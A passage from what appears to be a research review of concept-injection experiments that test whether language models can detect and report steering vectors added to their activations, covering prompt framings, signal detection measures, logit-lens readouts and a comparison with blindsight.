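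Lindsey's question asks both whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, so a model that says "yes" has to name something. The word "injected" also requires the model to know that the thought came from outside. The table shows how different kinds of access could lead to the same score.

| What the model has access to | Possible answer | Detection score | Joint score |
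|---|---|---|---|
| The change and the concept | "Yes, it's about bread" | Success | Success |
| The change only | "Yes, it's about apples" | Success | Failure |
| The change only | "No", because it can't name a thought | Failure | Failure |
| The concept, but not where it came from | "No", perhaps with a remark about bread | Failure | Failure |
| Neither | "No" | Failure | Failure |

Scoring detection separately makes a large difference. With injections at layer 30, Llama would score 13% if it had to name the concept and 32% if it only had to claim a detection. But separate scoring can't recover a detection that the model didn't report because it couldn't name the concept. The experimenter has to ask about detection alone to capture those cases.

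### Which representations a model can report

The model never detects some concepts, such as "silk", perhaps because a vector can represent a concept in a form the model cannot report. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) tested which forms are reportable, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

They start by looking for directions in the residual stream that make the model ready to say a given word. For each layer ℓ, they calculate a matrix:

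*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

The derivative describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t*′. The researchers average it over tokens and over a thousand text samples to get *J*(ℓ). Multiplying *J*(ℓ) by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, such as "lightning". Because of the averaging, these directions reflect a readiness to mention something across many contexts rather than a push towards a word in one context. J-space is the researchers' name for all the states they can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

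They then made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The median J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled the two parts to the same length and injected each while the model read a question about implanted thoughts. Pure J-space directions led the model to name the concept on most trials, and the J-space part, at its best strength, did so nearly as often. The remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength. When they also held the concept's J-space values at their normal level, so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there, the remainder had almost no effect.

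A test on the model's own choices gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the representations did so on 5%.

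Most of what Lindsey's method adds to a model therefore seems to have little influence on what the model reports. Two vectors of the same length could both represent their concepts in a form a probe can read, while only one has a substantial reportable part. The vectors for "garlic" and "silk" might differ in this way. An experimenter could test this by measuring the J-space part of each vector and checking whether it predicts the detection rate. The same difference might explain why a probe could recognise pain almost perfectly in Ferrara's Qwen model even though the model never named it.

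Part of this result follows from the definition of the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues chose its directions for their effect on words, so whatever lies outside it should affect words less. They also measured the word the model gave as the thought's content, which is evidence about identification more than detection. Finally, their method finds only concepts with a single-token name, so the model may still be able to report a state outside the J-space in other words.

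Their work also suggests that some default guesses come from the prompt itself. When nothing was injected and the answer already claimed a detection, Sonnet 4.5's most likely guess was "elephant". "Elephant" was also prominent in the J-space while the model read the question, so the guess may have been an accurate report of a concept the prompt had activated. Lederman and Mahowald found no such precursor for "apple" in Qwen. Without an injection, the logit lens, which reads intermediate layers as if they were the last, gave "apple" a probability of at most 0.014% at any layer.

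Information can also guide a model's behaviour without being in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear there and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So the model can use information without having it in reportable form, and can bring it into that form when asked about it.

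In a test with a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model say that the passage was in French, but it kept writing in Spanish. It still answered correctly that someone had inserted a French sentence into the passage. A model may therefore be able to notice an anomaly without accessing the content through the J-space. This fits content-agnostic detection, although the anomaly here was in the text, not in the model's own activations.

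Even if a concept is in the J-space, the model can't report it unless information about it reaches the answer. Attention heads move information between tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that best relay J-space directions, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

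Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired these experiments, accept reportability as a sign of access, as they do for people (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). But they distinguish access from self-monitoring, a system's ability to gather information about itself and use it in reasoning, and they see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring in Claude. A question about an *injected* thought requires some self-monitoring. A model could have "ocean" available for speech and reasoning without having information about where it came from. It might then say "the ocean" if asked what it was thinking about, and "no" if asked about an injected thought.

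Dehaene and Naccache also warn that a report need not describe what the model did. In earlier work at Anthropic, a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They think the J-space may have the same limitation, though they say there is not yet enough evidence.

They also argue that information enters awareness in the human brain in an all-or-nothing way, and they wanted better evidence that the J-space works like this. Gurnee and colleagues later fed the model mixtures of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the model, the activations settled on one country or the other. If injected concepts behave similarly, a weak injection could leave a trace that a probe can detect but that the model can't report, even faintly.

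### When "nothing reportable" means no access

If a state represents a concept and affects what the model does but cannot influence the model's reports, the model lacks introspective access to that state. Failing to report it is therefore still a failure of introspection, even though the state is unreportable.

Gurnee and colleagues draw a comparison with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual system can guess where an object is better than chance while reporting no awareness of having seen it. Because their guesses are better than chance, their denials are evidence that they lack access to the visual information, not that the information was absent.

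A model's denial supports a similar conclusion if the experimenter can show that:

- The vector represents the concept in this model, for instance because it makes the model talk about it.
- What remains of the injection affects the model's other behaviour in the same context.
- The model still says no when the question asks only for what it might have access to, such as whether anything has changed or what it is thinking about.

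The objection still holds if the vector doesn't represent the concept, because there was then no injected thought to ask about. It also limits what a "no" to Lindsey's compound question can show. A model that denies having an injected thought but says "the ocean" when asked what is on its mind may have access to the thought but not to where it came from.

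## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Several researchers have tested the "bad prompt" objection by rewording the question while keeping the injection the same. One open model went from detecting almost nothing to clear detection when the prompt changed, but the same change ruined another model's good results. The objection therefore needs to be tested on the model that produced the denials.

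### Four framings and six documents

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the injection, which they call framings, with six choices of background document to make 24 prompts. They tested all 24 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B using their two-turn protocol, in which the injection ends before they ask the question. They averaged the results over nine concepts and ten versions of each concept's vector.

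| Framing | What the researchers tell the model | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | They can inject patterns of activity, or "thoughts", into its mind | "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" |
| False | They have retrained its weights to make a concept more prominent | "Do you detect finetuning to favour some concept in your previous message?" |
| Vague | They can make a concept more salient, but won't say how | "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" |
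| Poetic | A concept may be echoing or lingering | "Is anything echoing for you right now?" |

The false framing describes retraining that never happened, since the researchers added a steering vector in every case. Every framing except the poetic one says that half the trials are controls. The literal framing follows Lindsey's script, but it ends by stating that a concept "has been injected into this message", even on control trials. A model that relied only on this sentence would answer "yes" every time.

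The background document was one of the following, and the researchers matched the last five for length at least roughly:

- No document.
- A pro-introspection document. It tells the model that the claim that it can't introspect is wrong, explains how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, and reproduces the abstract of Lindsey's paper.
- Meaningless filler text in mock Latin.
- A poetic text about salience and attention.
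- A cheerful text about gardening, which opens by correcting the belief that nobody can grow vegetables on a small balcony.
- A history of introspection in human psychology, which never mentions AI.

With the literal framing and no document, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% on control trials and 0.3% on injected trials. With the pro-introspection document, those probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The injection was the same in both cases, so the small difference without the document can't be because the injected state was too faint to affect the answer.

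To compare all 24 prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of control trials that get a "no":

balanced accuracy = ½ · [*H* + (1 − *F*)]

Guessing would score 50%. The literal framing scored 50.1% without a document, 69.6% with the pro-introspection document, and at most 57% with any other document. The false framing scored 84% with the pro-introspection document and at most 61% with any other. The vague framing scored 68% without a document and between 72% and 84% with one. Its score with the mock Latin document, 84.0%, was the highest of all 24 pairs.

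Some prompts made the answers misleading. Adding the poetic document to the literal framing raised the probability of "yes" to 47% on control trials, and injecting a concept under that prompt lowered the probability.

### Discrimination and willingness to say yes

A model's hit rate can rise because the model has become better at telling injected trials from controls, or because it has become more likely to say "yes" on both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use in experiments on faint lights and sounds, separates these two changes. It assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence passes a cut-off. The amount follows a bell curve for each type of trial, with a higher average for injected trials than for controls.

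Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ · [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. If *d*′ is zero, the model answers "yes" equally often on injected trials and controls. A positive *c* means the model is biased toward answering "no".

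Without the document, *z*(0.3%) is −2.75 and *z*(0.2%) is −2.88. With it, *z*(39.9%) is −0.26 and *z*(0.8%) is −2.41. The published rates for the literal framing therefore give:

| Document | *F* | *H* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Pro-introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

The document mainly improved how well the answers distinguished injected trials from controls. The criterion also fell, meaning the model became more likely to say "yes" in general, but that accounts for very little of the gain. If *d*′ had stayed at 0.13 while the false-positive rate rose to 0.8%, the hit rate would have reached only about 1.1%.

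Balanced accuracy can hide this difference. Another prompt with a hit rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30% would have a balanced accuracy of 70%, almost the same as with the pro-introspection document, but a *d*′ of only 1.05. A reader who sees only balanced accuracy can't tell a cautious model that is usually right when it says "yes" from one that often reports injections that never happened.

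The values of *d*′ here come from averaged probabilities rather than from counts of written answers. For each prompt, the model assigns a fixed probability to "yes", which is the share of "yes" answers the experimenter would get by sampling the model's next word many times. Averaging can hide large differences between concepts. A mean of 39.9% could come from nine concepts near 40%, or from four near 90% and five near zero, and a single *d*′ would describe the second case badly.

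The conclusion also holds without the bell curves. In a blog post on an earlier version of the work that used 16 prompts, Pearson-Vogel (writing as vgel), Vaněk and colleagues measured the same change in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. With the document, the injection shifted the model towards "yes" by 4.4 logits. Without the document, the same calculation from the rates gives about 0.4.

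A high *d*′ also doesn't show why the answers differ. *Introspection or entropy?*, which replicates concept injection in open models, found that injections can also raise the score for "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" But in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, responses to plain factual questions barely changed, so a general push towards "yes" is unlikely to explain the 39.9%.

### The same prompts in two larger models

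Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger open models, with three versions of each vector instead of ten. These are the balanced accuracies for the literal framing:

| Model | No document | Pro-introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B did much better with any document, scoring between 79% and 94% under the literal framing. The pro-introspection document had no special advantage, so its argument that AI models can introspect probably did not cause the improvement. The model's highest score, 96.6%, came from the false framing with the poetic document.

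A published null result for this model may also depend on the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, whose paper questions whether language models introspect at all, reported that Qwen2.5-72B did not reproduce the detection effect in their set-up. The 55% score without a document is close to their finding, and the higher scores with one suggest that their prompt may have contributed to the null result. The set-ups differ in other ways, so rerunning their experiment with a document added would be a better test.

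Under the literal framing without a document, the injection raised Llama-3.3-70B's probability of answering "yes" by 50.5 percentage points. With the pro-introspection document added, the model claimed an injected thought on 97% of control trials. Its accuracy was 37.9%, which at that false-positive rate implies a hit rate of about 73% and a *d*′ of about −1.3. The injection therefore still affected the answers, but in the wrong direction, making "yes" less likely.

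The same document therefore improved discrimination in one model and reversed it in another, so a prompt's success in one model is weak evidence that it will work in another. An experimenter who chose this document because it worked in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and then tested Llama-3.3-70B would have wrongly concluded that Llama could not detect injections.

### Smaller changes to the script

Macar and colleagues found much more stable results in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. They compared seven variants, keeping the injection settings fixed for each model:

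| Variant | How it treats the model |
|---|---|
| Original | Explains the experiment as Lindsey does and asks about an injected thought |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing |
| Skeptical | Says that only 20% of trials have an injection, when 50% do, and asks for caution |
| Structured | Requires a fixed format beginning "Detection: Yes/No" |
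| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, or as something on the tip of the tongue |
| Unprompted | Explains nothing and asks whether the model notices anything unusual |

With the original, alternative, skeptical and anti-reward versions, both models detected injections at moderate rates and never claimed one on a control trial. The structured version suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen model. With the hints and unprompted versions, both models detected fewer injections and gave more false positives.

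The results from Pearson-Vogel's grid are consistent with this stability. Most of these variants keep Lindsey's explanation and change one of its conditions, whereas the grid replaces the explanation or adds several hundred tokens of new material. The two variants that departed furthest from the original explanation did change the results. The vector also stayed in place while Gemma and Qwen3 answered, which may have made them less dependent on a helpful prompt than a model relying on stored traces. Both models already detected injections under the original wording, so their results don't show whether a new prompt could get a model that scores at chance to detect them.

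Macar and colleagues also tried swapping the user and assistant roles in the script, removing the role labels, and presenting the dialogue as plain text. Gemma detected injections less often with these changes, but still without false positives. When they turned the script into a story about an AI, or a narrative about a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, the model began to make up injected thoughts. A fictional frame encourages the model to invent an interesting answer, so it is a poor choice for an experiment on detection.

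### Simpler questions

Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. He injected concepts at strength 2, in the layer that had worked best with his original script. The model answered yes in 42% of the 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one. Only 2 of the 50 answers given with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. One described amphitheaters "made of pure cognitive structure", and the other described different textures of remembering after an injection of "memories".

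These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.64 and a *c* of 0.52. With the original script, Opus 4.1 said "yes" on at least 20% of injected trials, counting only answers that also named the concept, and on none of 100 control trials. Since *z*(0) is infinite, a common correction adds half a "yes" and one trial to the control count, which makes the false-positive rate about 0.5% and *d*′ at least 1.7. The open question therefore made Opus 4.1 much more likely to say "yes" and worse at distinguishing injected trials from control trials.

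Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original script primes the model, making it better at detecting injections. Another, simpler reason could be that "anything unusual" covers the strangeness of the question, the conversation and the model's own existence, so a "yes" on a control trial isn't clearly false. The comparison also used the layer that worked best for the original script, which gave that script an advantage.

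He also asked "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?", this time adding the vector at every token. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 said they were thinking about the injected concept significantly more often than the other Claude models. An impulse to talk about the concept could produce these answers on its own, as in his "love" example.

If a vector for bread makes the model more likely to talk about bread, the model may claim an injected thought because that answer lets it do so. Lindsey tested another variant of the prompt that added "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice", which lets the model talk about bread after answering "no". Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, against about 20% with the original wording. The difference is about one answer, though 50 trials could easily miss a moderate drop.

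### Fragile results in a small model

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) make the strongest claim that wording matters, in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks, trying many combinations of layer, strength and vector type for each. An answer counted as a success only if it was both correct and coherent.

| Task | Chance | Average over all settings | Best setting |
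|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and name the concept, using Lindsey's script | about 0% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Say what concept it is thinking about | about 0% | 1.7% | 20% |
| Pick the concept from ten | 10% | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Pick the concept from two | 50% | 24.2% | 55.6% |
| Judge whether a thought about a named word was injected | 50% | 19.6% | 60% |
| Classify the strength of the injection | 25% | 18.3% | 70% |

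Hahami and colleagues conclude that introspection in this model is fragile, because it matches Claude's 20% with Lindsey's script but scores barely above chance on closely related tasks. That comparison understates the model's performance on the related tasks. If the model had access to the concept on 20% of trials and guessed on the rest, it would score 20% + ½ · 80% = 60% when choosing between two answers, and 28% when choosing among ten. It scored 60% and 55.6% on the two tasks with two answers, which is about what 20% access would predict.

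Only the ten-option task falls well short of the prediction, and there may be too few answers to show much. Its 18.2% could be 2 answers out of 11, and 55.6% could be 5 out of 9. Choosing the best of many settings also inflates every figure in the last column. Incoherent or otherwise unusable answers probably pulled down the averages in the middle column, since scores of 24.2% and 19.6% are far too low for guessing on tasks with a 50% chance level.

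The 70% accuracy in classifying strength is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems, because in the best setting the strength was always 9 and the right answer was always "moderate". A model that tended to answer "moderate" would score well there without reading its own state. A fair test would mix the strengths and check whether the model's answers rise with them.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* shows that the score depends on the task. Because the tasks differ in their chance levels, in how much the model has to report, and in whether the question names the concept, the paper doesn't show that a small change in wording destroys an ability.

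### What each feature of the prompt does

Most of these experiments change several features of the prompt at once. Comparing them still gives some idea of what each feature does.

Describing the mechanism accurately doesn't seem to matter much. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the false framing matched or beat the literal one with the pro-introspection document. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this to suggest that the model can't tell what kind of change someone has made. Telling the model that there may have been a change does seem to help. The vague framing leaves out the method but still includes the fact that a researcher makes one concept more salient on half the trials. The unprompted variant and Lindsey's question about anything unusual omit this information, and the model discriminated worse with either of them than with the original script.

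There is little evidence on how the stated injection rate affects answers. A model that took the rate into account would be less willing to say "yes" when the researcher called injections rare, so its criterion should rise while its *d*′ stays the same. The skeptical variant both lowers the stated rate and asks for caution, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that detection remains moderate when both are made. False positives were already at zero under the original prompt, so caution could not reduce them.

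The effect of answer format differs between models. The fixed format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Claude models sometimes name injected concepts freely, but vgel and colleagues could not get Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to do so and recovered the concepts only with the numbered list. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable benefit from a list, though Hahami and colleagues judged only its written answers. The list also gives the model the correct concept's name, and in Lederman and Mahowald's priming experiment, supplying the name helped identification more than detection.

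Asking what the thought is about could bias a model toward "yes" if it is inclined to mention the concept, or toward "no" if it can't name one. The alternative and anti-reward variants are evidence against the first effect, since both weaken the incentive to say "yes" and detection continued. The anti-reward variant is also some evidence against the second, because the model no longer had to name a concept but still detected injections at only moderate rates. However, the penalty for naming concepts may itself distract the model.

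Longer prompts can improve or worsen results. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, adding mock Latin to the prompt had little effect with the literal framing but raised the result with the vague framing from 68% to 84%. In Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald found that a longer first-person prompt reduced detections when the injections were in the early layers.

In Pearson-Vogel's grid, document length is also confounded with the amount of injection. The document is part of the first user message, which the model reads while the vector is active, so a longer document leaves more altered tokens for the model to attend to when it answers. The mock Latin may have helped because it left a larger trace. If so, the "nothing to report" objection partly explains the weaker result without it. A larger trace can't explain most of the pro-introspection document's success with the literal framing, because the mock Latin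 had the same number of tokens and did much less. An experimenter could settle this by putting the document in the second message, after the injection has ended.

Claims about what AI can do had the most varied effects. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the pro-introspection document did better than text with the same length, a similar tone or a related topic, so something in its content mattered. The document asserts that the model can introspect, explains how, and summarizes evidence that Claude models sometimes do, but the grid doesn't show which of these helped. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document led to false claims on almost every control trial.

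### Why the vague question might do better

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer two explanations for the success of the vague framing but have tested neither. First, mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, which the vague and poetic framings avoid. This would explain why the pro-introspection document works best under the literal framing, where there is a denial to overcome, but gives the worst concept readout of the six under the poetic framing. Second, models may represent what currently seems prominent more naturally than what someone has done to their activations, because their pretraining text rarely depicts language models that can report such changes.

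The first explanation supports the "bad prompt" objection. If the second is right, the model may have access to a salient concept but not to where it came from, so its "no" to the literal question would reflect a real limit. Removing the trained habit should close most of the gap between the two framings if the first explanation is right, but leave most of it if the second is.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept that a model could answer the vague question correctly just because the concept is active. The 84% is therefore weaker evidence for the objection than the smaller gain from the pro-introspection document. The document left the literal question unchanged, so an easier question can't explain the rise in *d*′ from 0.13 to 2.15.

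### Choosing prompts before seeing the results

With enough prompts, one will probably appear to work by luck. If a model can't detect injections at all, and an experimenter tests 24 prompts with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. This assumes that the tests are independent, which they wouldn't be if they used the same concepts, but the risk remains large. An experimenter can reduce it by fixing the prompts and the analysis before running any injected trials:

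1. Include Lindsey's script unchanged, so that the results can be compared with earlier experiments.
2. Change one feature at a time. For example, compare stated injection rates of 20% and 50% in otherwise identical prompts, without adding an instruction to be cautious.
3. Include a question that asks only whether anything was injected, and another that asks what concept seems prominent. Report them separately.
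4. Pair every background document with filler of the same length, and keep the number of tokens under injection the same in all conditions.
5. Give every prompt the same search over layers and strengths. Settings tuned for one prompt put the others at a disadvantage.
6. Choose the best prompt and settings on one set of concepts, then measure its performance on concepts that played no part in the choice.
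7. Publish the hit rate and false-positive rate for every prompt, including those that failed, along with *d*′ and *c*.
8. Decide in advance what would count against the objection, such as a *d*′ below a stated value for every prompt on the new concepts.

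## Measuring detection without relying on the spoken answer

Rewording the question can reveal a detection that a model doesn't report. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can instead keep the question the same and look for signs of detection other than the written answer.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

An experimenter can read the probability of "yes" directly after one forward pass, which is a single run of the text through all the model's layers. Estimating that probability by counting written answers is slower, because the model picks each word partly at random and the experimenter therefore needs many answers.

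The difference matters when "yes" is rare. With the literal question and no document, injections raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. At 0.3%, an experiment with 50 injected trials has an 86% chance of recording no "yes" at all. Even 1,000 trials of each type would give about two "yes" answers on controls and three on injected trials. The number of samples needed per condition is roughly:

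*n* ≈ 7.85 · [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the probabilities of "yes" without and with an injection. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to the averages in *Latent Introspection* and to two individual concepts from an earlier blog post, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*.

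| Prompt and concept | Control | Injected | Samples needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document, "bread" | 0.150% | 0.193% | 145,000 |
| No document, average of nine concepts | 0.2% | 0.3% | 39,000 |
| No document, "cat" | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3,800 |
| Pro-introspection document, average of nine concepts | 0.8% | 39.9% | 13 |

Reading the probability takes one forward pass for the control and one for each injected vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used ten versions of each of nine vectors, so each prompt needed about 90 injected passes. Each injected pass covers only one prompt and one vector, so an experimenter still needs many vectors to find out whether a shift is typical.

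This measurement depends on starting the answer with "The answer is". Without those words the model might begin with "I", and the probability of "yes" as the first word would miss most of its affirmative answers. *To See or To Please* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, avoids this by scoring whole sentences. It replaces an image with a blank one and measures how much more probable statements such as "The image is completely black" become, averaged over their tokens. An experimenter could score "I notice an injected thought" in the same way. The method keeps the largest gain among several statements, which will often be above zero by chance, so the experimenter needs a cut-off based on pairs of control trials.

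Measuring very small shifts also requires precise arithmetic. In vgel.me's figures, the probability of "no" fell from 100% to 99.609% for both "cat" and "bread", even though "yes" gained only 0.043 percentage points for "bread". That fall of 1/256 is one rounding step just below 1 in the 16-bit number format Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. The reported change in "no" is therefore probably a rounding effect, and experimenters looking for shifts this small should calculate the final probabilities at higher precision.

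A higher probability of "yes" shows that the injection affected the model's answer, even though the written answers looked the same. But an injection might push many unrelated answers towards "yes", so the higher probability doesn't show that the model detected anything. A shift from 0.2% to 0.3% is also too small to strongly support the "bad prompt" objection.

The small shifts under a poor prompt would be better evidence if they predicted which concepts a better prompt recovers. The two concepts in the blog post fit this pattern. "Cat" moved more than "bread" both without the document and with it. With the document, "cat" reached 53% and "bread" reached 20%. Two concepts would fall in the same order by chance half the time, so the test needs many more concepts.

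### Looking at earlier layers

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer:

*p*(ℓ) = softmax( *W* · norm(*h*(ℓ)) )

Here *h*(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before scoring, and *W* is the matrix that gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because a model's middle layers may assign more probability to a different form from the one in its output.

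In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection ended at layer 42, but the probability of "yes" didn't begin to rise until about layer 48. This delay suggests that later layers produced the signal and that the injected vector didn't itself point towards "yes". The gap between injected and control trials was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Both larger models also showed a drop in the final layers.

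A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 is not enough to show detection, because control trials can have one too. The earlier "cat" experiments on vgel.me showed two separate rises in this probability. The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and the long document. The second, peaking around layers 60 to 62, appeared in every condition, though it was weaker without an injection. The last two layers also lowered the probability in every condition, so this drop alone doesn't show that the model is suppressing a detection. Post-training is one possible cause of the drop.

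The blog post warns that the logit lens can mislead. It decodes a middle layer's state as if it were the final layer's, so "yes" might be prominent there only because the question calls for a yes or a no.

Lederman and Mahowald injected Lindsey's 50 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, then applied the lens to trials where the model had answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but it fell in the late layers. The injections probably didn't just make "yes" more likely in general, because they lowered the ratio on unrelated questions whose answer is no.

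These results are the most direct evidence that a model can show signs of detection even when its written answer denies it, but a large relative increase in the probability of "yes" can still leave that probability small. If "yes" is 100,000 times less likely than "no" on control trials, a thousandfold increase still leaves it 100 times less likely.

Concepts that the model reports on some trials and denies on others also complicate the comparison. The model's state before it answers is the same whichever answer it then picks, so a concept it usually detects would show a strong "yes" signal even on the few trials where the model denied it. To find out whether the model detects concepts it never reports, an experimenter should analyse those concepts separately.

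### Making the model choose

Macar and colleagues prefilled Gemma3-27B's answer with "yes", which separates the model's ability to name a concept from its willingness to report one. Their "forced identification rate" is the share of injected trials on which the model then names the right concept. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers, accepting closely related concepts but not incoherent text.

Because this rate was well above the detection rate, it is tempting to conclude that the model often knew about an injection it had denied. Two other experiments on the same 100 concepts argue against this. In each, the researchers left the injection in place and reset a group of internal features to their values without an injection:

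| Features reset in Gemma3-27B | Detection | Forced identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| Up to 200 late features that promote "No" | 10.1% | 46.2% |
| About 441,000 earlier features that respond to injections | 13.8% | 38.3% |

Resetting the "No" features removed about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct forced identifications. The model could still often name the concept after losing much of its ability to detect injections. So a forced identification rate above the detection rate doesn't show that the model detected the injection without reporting it.

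The vector probably also contributes to forced identification by directly making the model more likely to output the concept's name. Forced identification increases when the researchers inject the vector in later layers, as this direct effect would predict, whereas detection peaks when they inject it in the middle layers. Hahami and colleagues study detection instead of naming for this reason.

vgel.me tried a similar prefilled "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after removing the vector. The probability of "cat" then reached only about 0.5%, and the words that gained most were ones like "inject", "concept" and "thought". The models and methods differ, but the result suggests that much of Gemma's success depended on the vector still being there.

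An experimenter using forced identification should remove the vector before the model answers, and run controls with the same prefilled words to see how often the model names each concept without an injection. Asking which of two passages had the injection is a better way to measure detection, because the result doesn't depend on the model's tendency to say "yes" and neither answer contains the name of the concept.

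### Denials and guesses in human vision

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people who deny seeing something but can still guess what or where it was. They distinguish the subjective threshold, below which people say they see nothing, from the objective threshold, which is usually lower and below which their guesses are no better than chance. When a stimulus falls between the two, people deny seeing it but still guess better than chance, and blindsight is an extreme case of this.

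An old criticism is that some of these people are just cautious. Someone with a faint impression of a light may say "no" because they aren't sure, but use it when they have to guess. This is close to the "bad prompt" objection, because the information was available but the question set too high a standard for reporting it.

Signal detection theory offers a way to test this criticism. Suppose a light appears in one of two time intervals and the person has to say which. If the same evidence supports both this choice and the person's yes-or-no answers, then sensitivity on the yes-or-no task, *d*′, predicts how often the choice will be right:

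*P*(correct) = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

Φ is the inverse of *z*. Caution raises the response criterion, *c*, but leaves sensitivity, *d*′, unchanged. If caution explains the denials, forced-choice accuracy should therefore match the value predicted from *d*′. If accuracy is higher, something other than caution is making the yes-or-no answers worse.

*Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) cites 1997 work by Azzopardi and Cowey in which yes-or-no detection in blindsight remained much poorer than forced choice after the √2 correction. The paper also lists a second sign of blindsight, that patients have no sense of which of their discriminations are right.

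For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the literal question, the same formula predicts 54% accuracy in choosing between an injected passage and a control without a document (*d*′ = 0.13), and 94% with the pro-introspection document (*d*′ = 2.15). If the model scored 80% without the document, its yes-or-no answers would fail to reflect most of the information it could use. These predictions are rough because the formula assumes that the evidence varies from trial to trial, whereas a model gives "yes" the same probability every time the prompt and injection are the same.

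Llama 3.1 8B may show a gap of this kind. Hahami and colleagues found that it picked the injected sentence out of ten up to 88% of the time, but they attribute its apparent success on the yes-or-no question to a general shift in its answers. The two tasks use different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A gap like this could come from a badly worded yes-or-no prompt or from a lack of access, in which the injection guides the model's choices without the model recognising it, as in blindsight. Trying other yes-or-no questions would help to separate these explanations. If one of them raises *d*′ to the level implied by the forced choices, the original wording was at fault. If none does, lack of access is the better explanation.

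The second sign of blindsight suggests also asking the model how confident it is after each forced choice. If its confidence is higher when it is right, it has some information about how good its evidence is.

### Information the model may not use

A probe may be able to decode a signal that the model doesn't use. *To See or To Please* gives an example from vision-language models. The researchers trained linear probes on the last-text-token activations of nine models to distinguish real images from blank ones. At the best layer, every probe was at least 99% accurate, yet the models made up answers about the blank images at rates from 1.1% to 99.4%. The made-up answers don't show that the models lacked access to the information, since a model might detect that an image is blank and still try to give the user an answer.

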